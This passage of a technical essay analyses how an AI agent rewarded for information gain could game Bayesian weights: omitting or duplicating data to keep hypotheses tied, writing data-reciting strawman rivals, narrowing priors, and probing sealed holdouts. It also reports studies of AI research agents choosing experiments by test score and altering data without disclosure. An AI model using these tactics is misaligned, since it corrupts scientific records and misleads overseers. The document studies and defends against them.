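where s(y) is the chance of keeping an outcome y, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes y′. The same record of ten heads and four tails can then give very different weights, depending on what we know about the gaps.

| What is known about the missing tosses | Weight of the biased coin | Most an experiment can earn |
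|---|---|---|
| Six are missing at random | 0.74 | 0.83 bits |
| Six are missing, and all were tails | 0.011 | 0.09 bits |
| The number is unknown, and each tail had a 40% chance of staying in | 0.10 | 0.48 bits |
| The number is unknown, and so is each tail's chance of staying in | 0.31 | 0.90 bits |

The last row gives every chance from 0 to 1 the same prior probability. This inference is reasonable, but the limit is still higher than if we had taken the record at face value, because losing the tails made us less certain about the coin and greater uncertainty allows a larger reward. The agent can therefore still gain from losing data even after we correct the likelihood.

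Dawid also wrote in 1994, in a passage that *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes, that a Bayesian needs no adjustment for selection. This doesn't conflict with the 1977 paper, because the later passage is about choosing which quantity to report after conditioning on all the data, whereas dropping tails changes the data.

Whether selection matters is sometimes less obvious. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes an example from Mandel and Rinott, in which a researcher estimates a probability of success only after seeing at least two successes. Selection matters if all the experiments share one probability, but not if each experiment draws a new one from the prior.

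An agent studying a law of nature is in the second situation, because the law stays the same each time the agent repeats an experiment. Suppose the agent tosses one coin 20 times, starts again whenever it gets fewer than 14 heads, and finally reports a set with exactly 14. Ignoring this selection gives a weight of 0.75 to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the rest to the hypothesis that it is fair. But a fair coin gives at least 14 heads in only 5.8% of sets, while an 80% coin does so in 91%. Dividing each hypothesis's likelihood by that chance lowers the 80% hypothesis's weight to 0.16. The weight of 0.75 would be right if the agent drew a new coin for each set from a bag with equal numbers of fair and 80% coins.

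### Why an agent would want a tie

People who select data usually want a clear result. In p-hacking, a researcher tries different analyses or exclusions until a result looks statistically significant. By contrast, an agent rewarded for telling hypotheses apart can have the greatest expected information gain when the hypotheses have equal weights. Before each experiment, it can therefore increase its expected reward by leaving out existing data that would make the weights unequal.

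In the coin example, the agent would do better to drop five tails than six. The biased coin's weight would then be 0.53 and the limit 0.997 bits. The next toss would earn 0.073 bits, compared with 0.003 bits on the full record. Entering every head twice would work almost as well, giving a weight of 0.56. Dropping all 20 tosses would restore the limit to a full bit, but someone might notice that the data were missing.

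The agent can also collect rewards repeatedly for the same discovery. The test between the square and cube laws, with its one-in-ten error rate, earned 0.53 bits at equal weights. If every result stays in D and the pool doesn't change, the expected rewards for a series of tests total at most 1 bit. But if the agent omits each result before the next reward calculation, the weights return to one half every time. With a budget of 22 experiments, it could collect 11.7 bits by repeating one test.

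All of this can occur without the agent planning a fraud. It might label some early runs as pilots, or discard readings that look implausibly decisive. If those habits happen to raise its reward, training will make them more common.

### Results that go missing by accident

Scientific records have gaps because journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones and laboratories lose track of experiments that found nothing. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that language models inherit these gaps from the papers they learn from. They cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a model trained partly on unpublished failed syntheses predicted successful reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. They also argue that current systems should reconsider an assumed mechanism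 when a measurement contradicts it, but tend to discard the measurement as noise.

Accidental selection doesn't particularly tend to produce ties between hypotheses. Publication bias, for example, often makes the accepted hypothesis appear to fit the data better, which lowers the reward for challenging it. The agent then earns too little for an experiment worth doing, whereas a tie can earn it too much for a pointless one.

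More data don't fix the problem if the same selection continues. *Non-randomly missing data is hard* gives an example in which measurements vary with a standard deviation of 2, and the log odds of recording a measurement equal its value, so larger values are more likely to be recorded. If the true average is zero, the recorded measurements will average about 1.2. After 100 recorded measurements, that is six standard errors from zero, so the hypothesis that the true average is zero would lose almost all its weight even though it is correct.

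Selective reporting may be undetectable from the reported results. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) describes a literature that reports each result with a probability equal to the chance that the true effect is positive. The reported test statistics have exactly the same distribution as those in an honest literature where every effect is positive, even though a third of the reported results come from negative effects. Data-fit weights computed from those statistics could not distinguish this selective reporting from honest reporting of positive effects.

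*Posterior-Hacking* (Simonsohn, 2014) measured how easily selective reporting inflates Bayes factors. The simulated experiments compared two groups with no real difference. The researcher could add ten participants per group after seeing the first 20, choose among three outcome measures, drop a condition, or drop outliers. Using all four options gave a 20.8% chance of a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of an effect. Using only the option to add participants gave a 1.8% chance. This fits the earlier derivation, since that option keeps all the data.

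*Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (2025) makes a similar point about searching many noisy measurements for a large effect. The largest effect found may be large because of the search, and a report that doesn't mention the search will mislead readers.

Even when no data are left out, treating correlated measurements as independent overstates the evidence. If 20 readings share a calibration error that gives any two of them a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as precise as the average of 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or 1.9, independent readings. A system that counts them as 20 independent readings will usually set too small a reward for a check with a different instrument.

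### How AI research systems select results

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Each system tries several versions of an experiment, and a component chooses the best. The paper tested whether that component would favour a version for its score on the test data, which should play no part in choosing a method.

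The researchers assembled 20 projects for each system. From each project's log, they took five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then made a second set by reversing only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. Each system judged both sets ten times per project, for 200 choices in each condition.

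| System | Candidate by training and validation scores | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A judge might reasonably suspect a bug when a candidate has a good validation score but a poor test score, which could explain part of the shift away from the best candidate. But The AI Scientist v2 almost half the time picked the worst candidate, whose only advantage was a high test score.

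Luo and colleagues also found undisclosed changes to the data. In a separate test, they randomly flipped some of the labels, which capped honest test accuracy at 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In those three runs and two others, it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

Newer agents also select which results to report, sometimes with very little encouragement. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They didn't tell the agents to reach a particular answer. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report.

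In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew as they explored, and grew again when they chose what to report. On the immigration question, it reached 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports. Each analysis could be defensible on its own, so the bias showed up only when the analyses were compared.

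*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2026 case study, Owen's InnovationEval. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Little of the improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that fell outside the task's rules.

Users can also ask for data to be selected in their favour. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company that uses an agent to help run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. The agent sometimes recommended removing readings from unfavourable days, and some users had asked whether dropping a date would make their result significant.

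*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), however, examined two research projects by agents, including their code and the raw record of their model calls, and found no hidden or misrepresented results. Seven of 11 respondents had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The agents started with marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative findings. Selection is evidently not inevitable, but two projects are too few to establish how often agents behave this well.

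These studies concern agents that look for impressive or agreeable results. They don't show whether an agent rewarded for expected information gain would learn to keep rival hypotheses tied. An auditor who looks only for suspiciously strong findings might miss that behaviour, because it would leave the record inconclusive for too long.

### Adaptive data when every hypothesis is wrong

Even complete records can mislead if no hypothesis in the pool is true. MacKay suggested that the main weakness of choosing data for their expected information may be that it assumes the set of hypotheses is correct.

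*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem by fitting a straight line through the origin to data from the curve y = x². If the measurements are spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 1, the best slope is 0.75. If they are all near x = 1, the best slope is close to 1. A curve of the right form would have predicted well in both cases.

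The same thing happens to weights. Suppose the pool contains y = x/2 and y = x, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Over the range from 0 to 1, the two lines are equally far from the true curve on average, but y = x/2 matches it at x = 0.5 and y = x matches it at x = 1. Their predictions differ most at x = 1, so an agent that maximises expected information gain will measure there every time. After ten readings, the odds in favour of y = x will typically be about 150 to 1.

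The choice factors still cancel, and the Bayes factor correctly compares the two lines at x = 1, but it gives little information about the rest of the range.

An agent could exploit this without deleting any data. It would measure at x = 0.5 whenever y = x has the higher weight, and at x = 1 whenever y = x/2 does. The weights would keep returning towards a tie, and each reading would earn up to 0.04 bits at x = 0.5 or 0.16 bits at x = 1. The agent could continue until a test of absolute fit showed that each line misses badly at one of the two points.

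In Sloman and colleagues' simulations, the bias appeared when the model was too simple for the true curve, and it grew worse the further the model was from the truth. Models that assumed noisier measurements suffered less. The pattern also held in a simulated study of people's preferences. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) found that unrepresentative data are only part of the problem, because some experiments also amplify a wrong model's error while others reduce it. The paper proposes a rule for choosing experiments that accounts for this.

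*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that adaptive design uses the model both to choose the experiment and to interpret it. It proposes a more robust form of Bayesian updating for both steps. For a reward, a simpler precaution is to include some randomly chosen conditions in D and check whether the data from them give the hypotheses similar weights to those from the data the agent chose.

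### A record the agent cannot edit

The most direct protection against selective records is to have the instrument keep the records instead of the agent. The instrument logs the settings and outcome of every run before the agent sees the result, and the reward program computes the weights from that log. The agent can keep its own notebook, but it doesn't affect the reward.

The log has to include failed attempts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists retry rules among the choices that researchers can abuse, because an experimenter can repeat only the disappointing runs. Each reading also needs its own identifier so that nobody can count it twice.

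The log should contain measurements, not the agent's opinion of them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of existing agent runs. In runs that tried to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the experiments that the agent considered an improvement beat the best result so far. Later experiments built on 91% of those supposed improvements.

A correct number can also be attributed to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in papers by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these errors. Their own checker also tests whether the context identifies the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified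 only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable to a source. A reward program that reads the instrument's log directly avoids this matching problem.

Logs also help in auditing finished projects. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect selective reporting and three other faults. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. For selective reporting, the logs and code raised the share of cases it caught from 32% to 67%, but it also wrongly flagged 27% of the clean projects. This is accurate enough to help decide what a person should inspect, but too unreliable to set a reward.

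A complete log works only if the agent has no other way to run the experiment. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before collecting data, gives little protection when the subject of a study is a language model that anyone can query immediately and repeatedly. It proposes preregistering the study for a model that doesn't exist yet. An agent with a private copy of a simulator could likewise see the results before running the logged experiment. In a physical laboratory, it is easier to ensure that every experiment goes through one logged instrument.

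Some readings should be excluded, for example those taken while a cable was loose. The person or program that excludes them should see the state of the equipment but not the outcome. Alternatively, every hypothesis can include the same small chance that a reading is faulty. One bad reading then distorts the comparison much less, and nobody has to decide whether to remove it. Suppose a reading is two standard deviations from one law's prediction and six from another's. With Gaussian noise alone, it favours the first law by about 9 million to 1. If 2% of readings are faulty and could fall anywhere in a range 100 standard deviations wide, it favours the first law by only about 270 to 1.

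Another option is for someone else to compile the existing data before the agent starts. The agent then can't leave anything out, but that person may have relied on published results, which usually have gaps. New results must also be added to D as the agent works, or the agent can earn the same reward each time it repeats a test.

When it is unclear how a dataset was selected, the system can compute the weights under several rules for which data to include, then give the lowest resulting reward. For the 20 tosses, the full record limits the reward to 0.09 bits, so the agent gains nothing by proposing a rule that drops tails. An honest agent will sometimes lose reward because a rule includes readings from a broken instrument. The method works only if the omitted readings still exist.

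Miao and colleagues propose a related measure, the **m-value**, the probability that another plausible analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and log many analyses. The same idea applies to exclusions. Of the 15,504 ways to drop five of the 20 tosses, only 252, or 1.6%, drop five tails and bring the coins this close to a tie. One such case could be an accident, but an agent whose exclusions are repeatedly in the top 2% is probably selecting for reward.

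Each of Miao and colleagues' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Running a hundred would be cheap compared with a week of laboratory work, but too expensive to repeat for every attempt in a training run. For coins and simple laws, a program can recompute the weights without an agent, at almost no cost.

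## When the rival was written to fit the data

Even with a complete record of every measurement, the weights can mislead if a rival's author read the record before writing the hypothesis. The marginal likelihood is supposed to be the probability that a hypothesis gave to the data in advance, which requires the author to fix the hypothesis and its parameter prior before seeing the data. Authors have usually seen the data first. Yuh and colleagues, for example, show the language model all the observations so far and where the current equations miss them, then score its new equations on the same observations.

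If the favoured hypothesis is true, a rival fixed before anyone sees the data has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a Bayes factor of 100 against it. This guarantee doesn't hold for a rival written after seeing the data. With enough data, an author can always write a rival that makes the data 1,000 times more probable than the true hypothesis does.

### A rival that recites the data

The ten coin tosses from earlier came out HHTHHTHHTH. Suppose the agent now writes a rival hypothesis under which this exact sequence was certain. The rival's marginal likelihood is 1 and the fair coin's is 1/1,024, so with equal priors the rival gets a weight of 0.999.

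Averaging over parameters doesn't penalise this rival, because it has no parameters. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that such a model counts as simple because it can produce only one dataset. In their less obvious example, a neural network sets the average curve of a Gaussian process. Tuning the network to raise the marginal likelihood makes the curve follow the data closely, but the model's predictions elsewhere are poor and overconfident.

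A description-length prior does penalise the recitation. There are 1,024 possible lists of ten tosses, so specifying one takes 10 bits. This 10-bit penalty divides the rival's prior by 1,024, which exactly cancels its advantage.

An agent rewarded for expected information gain gets little from a rival with a weight of 0.999, because a test against it can earn at most 0.011 bits. The agent would do better to write just enough of the data into a strawman to raise its weight. For example, the hypothesis that the coin lands heads one time in ten could add that four particular tosses, all heads, were certain to land that way. The bias then has to explain only the other three heads and three tails, so the hypothesis's marginal likelihood rises to 0.1³ × 0.9³, or 0.00073, close to the fair coin's 0.00098.

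| Rival to the fair coin | Weight with no charge | Most an experiment can earn | Charge | Weight after the charge | Most an experiment can earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads one time in ten | 0.00007 | 0.001 bits | none | 0.00007 | 0.001 bits |
| The same, with four heads listed | 0.43 | 0.98 bits | 7.7 bits | 0.004 | 0.03 bits |
| All ten tosses listed | 0.999 | 0.011 bits | 10 bits | 0.5 | 1 bit |

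The 7.7-bit penalty is the information needed to specify which four of the ten tosses are exceptions, since there are 210 ways to choose them.

The last row shows that an exact penalty is not quite enough, because it leaves the full recitation tied with the fair coin, and a tie allows the largest reward. In practice, the recitation would take more than 10 bits. It also has to predict the next toss, or no experiment could test it. In the 32-symbol language used earlier, ten letters take 50 bits. The agent could read the tosses as a binary number and write it in decimal as 877, but the three digits would take 15 bits, and the program would need more symbols to unpack them. Even at 15 bits, the fair coin would lead by 32 to 1.

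### Narrowing the parameter prior

An author can also put information from the data into a parameter prior, which is harder to notice. Suppose a rival force law has one unknown constant, with a uniform prior from 0 to 100. The data give a best fit of 37.2 with a standard error of 0.1. The author then narrows the prior to run from 36.7 to 37.7.

The new range is a hundredth as wide, so the prior density inside it is 100 times as high. It still contains almost every value that fits well, so the marginal likelihood also rises by a factor of 100. If the rival was tied with the favourite, the rival's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Replacing the range with the single value 37.2 would multiply the original marginal likelihood by about 400.

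The gain is smaller if the data only weakly constrain the constant. For the coin with an unknown bias, even fixing the chance of heads at its best-fitting value of 0.7 raises the marginal likelihood less than threefold, because a wide range of values fit the ten tosses.

An agent rewarded for information gain would use this method on a rival that is losing. If the data favour the leading hypothesis by 100 to 1, the hundredfold gain in fit makes the two equally probable and raises the limit on the reward from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. Doing the same with three constants could make up a deficit of a million to one.

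Because such bounds use the data twice, Murphy doesn't treat the agent's weights as properly calibrated Bayes factors. Checking that the bounds are finite doesn't solve the problem. Murphy proposes two safeguards:

- Set each parameter's range from the mechanism and the physical units before seeing any outcomes.
- If someone proposes new bounds later, score them only on data collected afterwards.

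The first safeguard works only if someone knows a sensible range in advance. The second gives no immediate credit for a useful correction to the bounds.

Narrowing a parameter's prior range gains nothing in Murphy's chemistry experiments, because BIC does not depend on the prior. But an author can still raise a hypothesis's weight by fitting a constant, writing the fitted value into the formula, and no longer counting it as a free parameter. With 25 observations, each constant treated this way multiplies the hypothesis's weight relative to the others by 5, so four constants multiply it by 625.

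A description-length prior can close both loopholes if it counts the digits of constants and bounds. The range "36.7 to 37.7" has two more digits than "0 to 100". Each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so the two extra digits add about 6.6 bits to the description length, which cancels the hundredfold gain from the narrower range.

Yuh and colleagues set parameter priors by fixed rules, which also prevents narrowing, but the language model can still choose the form of the equation after seeing the data.

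### Whether known data should count

A stricter rule would give a hypothesis no credit for data that its author already knew. Philosophers have long debated a similar rule, and in 1980 Clark Glymour argued that Bayesian reasoning seems committed to it. In Bayesian terms, evidence e supports a hypothesis h if p(h | e) is greater than p(h). But once we know e, its probability is 1, so p(h | e) equals p(h) and e doesn't support h. Philosophers call this the **problem of old evidence**.

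The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Colin Howson's reply, which is to use the probabilities we would have if we didn't know the evidence e. Similarly, we compute the marginal likelihood from the hypothesis and its parameter prior as if nobody had seen the data.

For a reward, ignoring known data would be a mistake, because refuting a strawman would earn the full bit again.

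Howson's reply doesn't settle how to treat the hypothesis that lists the results of the ten tosses, though. We can compute the probability it gives to those results, but nobody would have written it without seeing them. Before the tosses, it was one of 1,024 equally plausible lists, and its prior should reflect that.

Ronald Giere defended the rule that data can't support a hypothesis built to fit them. He argued that facts used to build a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it. Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Suppose 300 of 1,000 random draws are black, and we then propose that about 30% of the tickets are black. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though we built it from them.

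In a similar example from Deborah Mayo, a teacher averages a class's test scores and concludes that the class average is that number. Whatever the scores were, this method would have produced a hypothesis that fitted them and was true.

John Worrall's account explains why these cases differ from the recitation. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can work it out from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands support that wavelength only if we already have other reasons to accept the wave theory, and they do little to support the theory itself. Similarly, the draws from the urn support "30%" because we already know how random draws work.

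A marginal likelihood makes much the same distinction if the wavelength stays a free parameter with a range set in advance. The theory then scores lower because it spread its probability over wavelengths that turned out to be wrong. It avoids that lower score if the author writes in the fitted wavelength as though it had been known all along.

### Prediction and accommodation

**Accommodation** means building a hypothesis to fit data that are already known, rather than predicting them. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) discusses the common belief that data support a theory more strongly when they were predicted than when they were accommodated. In Maher's thought experiment, one person sees 99 apparently random coin tosses, recites them, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person announces the same 100 outcomes before any toss, and the first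 99 turn out to be right.

Most of us would trust the second person's prediction of the hundredth toss but not the first person's. Maher's explanation is that the correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method. Suppose only one person in a billion has such a method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so after 99 successes a reliable method is still a far better explanation than luck. The person who recited the tosses has given no evidence of having one.

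Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The difference between the two people then almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. A description-length prior leads to the same conclusion. A hypothesis that lists 99 random tosses takes about 99 bits to state and improves the fit by 99 bits, while "alternate" improves the fit just as much and takes far fewer bits to state.

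The ten tosses in our example also have a pattern, since HHTHHTHHTH is HHT repeated. There are eight patterns of length three, so specifying one takes 3 bits. Specifying a length between one and ten as well brings the total to 6.3 bits. The pattern fits the tosses 10 bits better than the fair coin does, so this rival leads by about 13 to 1. Although it was written after the data, it is still worth testing, and the next few tosses would test it.

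Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a bad method only when it does nothing to prevent overfitting, which means fitting the noise as well as the pattern. A scientist who balances fit against simplicity can safely use all the data. On this view, a successful prediction matters because it is evidence that the scientist did not overfit. One later objection is that there is no good reason to accept a key step in that argument.

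The objection matters less for an automated system, which can check for some kinds of overfitting. The reward program can measure the rival's length, fix the parameter priors and count the submitted hypotheses. It can't easily count the hypotheses a language model considered and dropped before submitting one. Mayo discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A rival chosen after a long private search can likewise look simple and fit well by luck, and only new data will show that the fit was luck.

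Hitchcock and Sober were also writing about scientists, who usually want their theories to be true. An agent that is rewarded when hypotheses are closely matched has no reason to avoid overfitting the rivals it writes, so the system has to guard against it.

### Scoring on data the author has not seen

The most direct protection is to freeze each rival before scoring it.

1. The agent submits the rival as a complete program, including its noise model and parameter prior.
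2. The system stores a copy that the agent can't change.
3. The system uses the data the agent has already seen to update the rival's parameters, but gives no credit for fitting them.
4. The system scores the rival on observations the agent hasn't seen, and scores every other hypothesis in the pool on the same observations.

The unseen observations can be ones not yet collected, or ones that the system collected earlier and kept sealed. If the system waits for later observations, a new rival has no score at first, so its weight equals its prior, and a strawman is worth a full bit as soon as the agent writes it. Sealed observations provide a score immediately. The one-in-ten coin's list of four exceptional tosses doesn't help it predict new tosses, so if the coin is fair, about nine sealed tosses would typically lower that rival's weight from 0.5 to 0.01.

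Sealing leaves the author with less data to work with. If there are only 20 readings and the system seals ten, an honest agent may miss the right law. Sealed readings also can't expose a copy of the favourite that differs from it only where nobody has measured.

A compromise would be to let the seen data count against a rival but never in its favour. A rival that fits the data badly would lose weight as usual. One that fits better than the existing hypotheses would count as tied with the best of them until sealed or later data separated the two. This would catch obvious strawmen without sealing any data. But a good new theory would get no credit for explaining a known puzzle. General relativity, for example, would have got none for explaining the irregularities in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades.

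A prequential score, which grades a hypothesis on how well it predicts each observation from the earlier ones, doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the author has read all the data, the formula can contain information about later observations. For example, a hypothesis that lists the results of ten observed tosses gives each result a probability of 1 and gets a perfect prequential score.

Scientists take this distinction seriously when people are involved. Douglas and Magnus's *State of the field* (2013) discusses a scientist who already has the data and pretends to have predicted them, and quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner's view that this lie would be much like fabricating results. An automated system can make the same false claim by accident if it calls a score a forecast without recording when the hypothesis was written.

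Murphy's description of the agent distinguishes forecasting an observation from fitting it afterwards. One version of the agent's fit check makes a real forecast, because it scores a new observation before any model has used it. If the agent repeats the check after adding new models, it has already fitted them to that observation, so Murphy doesn't count the second result as a forecast. A reward based on frozen rivals would also need an archive of past forecasts, which the agent doesn't keep.

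In the fixed-pool test by Yuh and colleagues, the true law usually ranked first, even though the language model had seen half the observations when it wrote the alternatives. This result is some reassurance about rivals that are only partly fitted to the data.

### The conditional marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues proposed a score that looks similar to the one for frozen rivals. The **conditional marginal likelihood** leaves the first k observations unscored, an option discussed earlier:

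log p(yₖ₊₁, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₖ, m) = Σᵢ₌ₖ₊₁ⁿ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, m).

They wanted to find the model that would predict best after training. They argue that the full marginal likelihood instead measures how probable the data were before the model had learned anything. They consider it well suited to comparing hypotheses fixed in advance, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit, but unreliable for choosing among trained models.

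One of their examples uses 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves at nine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the first three. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the simpler model. With equal priors, the odds against the nine-frequency model, which contained the true curve, would be about 65 billion to 1.

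The cause was a parameter prior that allowed the high frequencies to be too strong. The larger model predicted better from about 50 points onward, but the smaller one had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297. This is another case of the catch-up phenomenon. Leaving 85 points unscored reversed the ranking, as did a better prior, under which higher frequencies were likely to be weaker. A model with that prior predicted well with both small and large samples.

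Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 image-recognition neural networks. With a narrow prior on the networks' parameters, those with higher estimated marginal likelihoods tended to be more accurate. With wide priors the relationship was reversed, although the prior had little effect on accuracy. The conditional marginal likelihood tended to be higher for more accurate networks under both narrow and wide priors. The largest networks of one type were exceptions, because they were accurate but overconfident.

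*On Bayesian Model Selection*, a 2024 reply in ICLR Blogposts, argues that the conditional score is close to ordinary cross-validation and that no single score is best for every purpose. It compared three regression models with different priors, trained on up to 500 observations. The full marginal likelihood didn't identify the model that predicted best, and a conditional score that left half the data unscored identified it only after about 400 observations.

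The reply also reports a bug in the original neural network experiments: the code had computed the error on held-out data instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected it and said that it affected one panel of one figure and didn't change their conclusion. The bug didn't affect the sine wave example, where the calculations were exact. The two sides still disagreed about whether the conditional score predicts accuracy better than a plain held-out test.

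The more important limitation for a reward is that an author who optimises the conditional score is still fitting the held-back points, so Lotfi and colleagues don't expect the score to cure overfitting. If the agent has read all ten tosses, a rival that recites them still gets a perfect score on the last five. Leaving observations unscored protects against a rival written to fit the data only if its author hadn't seen the scored observations.

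### How repeated attempts wear out a sealed set

Suppose the system seals 20 yes-or-no outcomes. A rival that guesses at random has a 0.006 probability of getting 16 or more right. But if the agent submits 1,000 random rivals, the probability that at least one of them does this well is 0.997. With 117 rivals, the probability is already about 0.5.

If a rival assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 20 outcomes and 16 of them occur, the data are 47 times as likely under the rival as under a hypothesis that assigns every outcome a probability of 0.5. With equal priors, the rival's weight would be 0.98, although it is worthless for predicting anything else.

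An agent that sees exact scores doesn't need luck. It can submit a rival that predicts "yes" 20 times, then change one prediction at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 20 submissions it knows every sealed outcome, and it could then write a strawman with exactly the exceptions needed to tie with the favourite.

Hiding the scores doesn't fully solve this during training, because the system uses the sealed outcomes to compute the weights, the weights affect the reward, and the reward changes the model. If thousands of attempts use the same sealed set, the model can learn which rivals do well on it without seeing a score.

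One remedy is to split the prior across all attempts, so that 1,000 rivals share the prior that a single one would have received. The lucky guesser's odds then fall from 47 to 1 in its favour to 21 to 1 against it, and its weight falls to 0.045. This works only if the system counts every attempt, including failed ones and those from earlier training runs on the same data.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The analyst works freely with a training set but can query the sealed set, or holdout, only through a program called Thresholdout. For example, the analyst might query what share of outcomes a rival predicts correctly.

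1. The program computes the share on both sets.
2. If the two answers are close, it returns the one from the training set, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the answer from the holdout with some random noise added.
4. Each answer of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget, and the program stops when the budget runs out.

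The program also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold. The method builds on differential privacy, a way of answering questions about a dataset so that no single entry has much effect on the answers. An analyst who can't learn much about any single entry can't easily fit the noise in the holdout. Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, where no method could really predict better than chance. Reusing an ordinary holdout to select variables produced a classifier that seemed right more than 60% of the time. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

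They used thousands of data points, and the method would be much less useful for 20 readings. With 20 outcomes, each one changes the share of correct predictions by five percentage points, so noise large enough to hide that change would also hide most real differences between hypotheses. The guarantee also applies only to averages of quantities with a limited range, and a log probability can be arbitrarily low. The system would have to limit how much a rival can lose on one observation, which would penalize strawmen less.

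For training on simulated laws, a simpler solution is to generate new sealed observations for every attempt, and preferably a new law as well. The sealed observations then don't lose their value through reuse, and generating more of them takes very little compute. In a real laboratory, each observation takes time and money, so it makes sense to limit submissions and save the last part of the sealed set for a final check.

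### Data the language model met in training

Sealing a data set doesn't help if a language model has already been trained on it. Published measurements, benchmark files and simulator code are often online, and a model trained on them may be able to write a rival hypothesis that fits the sealed data. Researchers call this **contamination**.

A language model that proposes a textbook rate law is using legitimate background knowledge, which chemists are also expected to have. John Maynard Keynes thought such knowledge was the real reason predictions seem impressive, because a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some other support. But a model that has memorized the published readings can fit them without understanding anything, so a good score is then little evidence of how it will do on a new experiment.

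Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested this with economic data in *The Memorization Problem*. A language model could often recall the exact values of economic indicators from before its training cutoff (the date its training data ends), but it couldn't recall values from after it. Telling the model to use only information available at an earlier date didn't reliably stop it from using what it remembered. Hiding company names also gave little protection, because the model could often identify the company from a few clues.

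In equation discovery, a language model may recite a famous formula instead of working it out. *LLM-SRBench* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, tries to prevent this by rewriting known equations in unfamiliar forms and adding synthetic ones. The best system they tested recovered the right formula in only 31.5% of cases. This low score could mean that recitation helped on older benchmarks, but unfamiliar formulas may also be harder to find for other reasons.

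The 2026 systems take several precautions. Yuh and colleagues usually hide the variable names, but the language model still receives the numerical ranges, which can contain clues. A variable ranging from 290 to 330, next to one ranging from 4 to 10, would look a lot like temperature in kelvins and pH.

Murphy's agents have no internet access and can't read the benchmarks' code or data files, so they can't look up the answers during a run. But the language model could still use what it learned in training. The glucose benchmark, for instance, is based on a simulator whose code has been public since 2018. There is no sign that the language model copied it, and Murphy's modified version may differ enough to make copying useless. The neuron benchmark is safer because it is new and five of its six neurons have nonstandard mechanisms.

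New measurements are the best protection against contamination. If the agent runs its own experiments, the results can't have been in the training data, so contamination mainly affects weights computed from published datasets. When a system has to start from such a dataset, it can use the published readings to fit parameters and rule out bad rivals, then repeat a few of the experiments and give credit only for predicting the new results. If a rival fits the published readings much better than the repeated ones, its author may have remembered the published readings.
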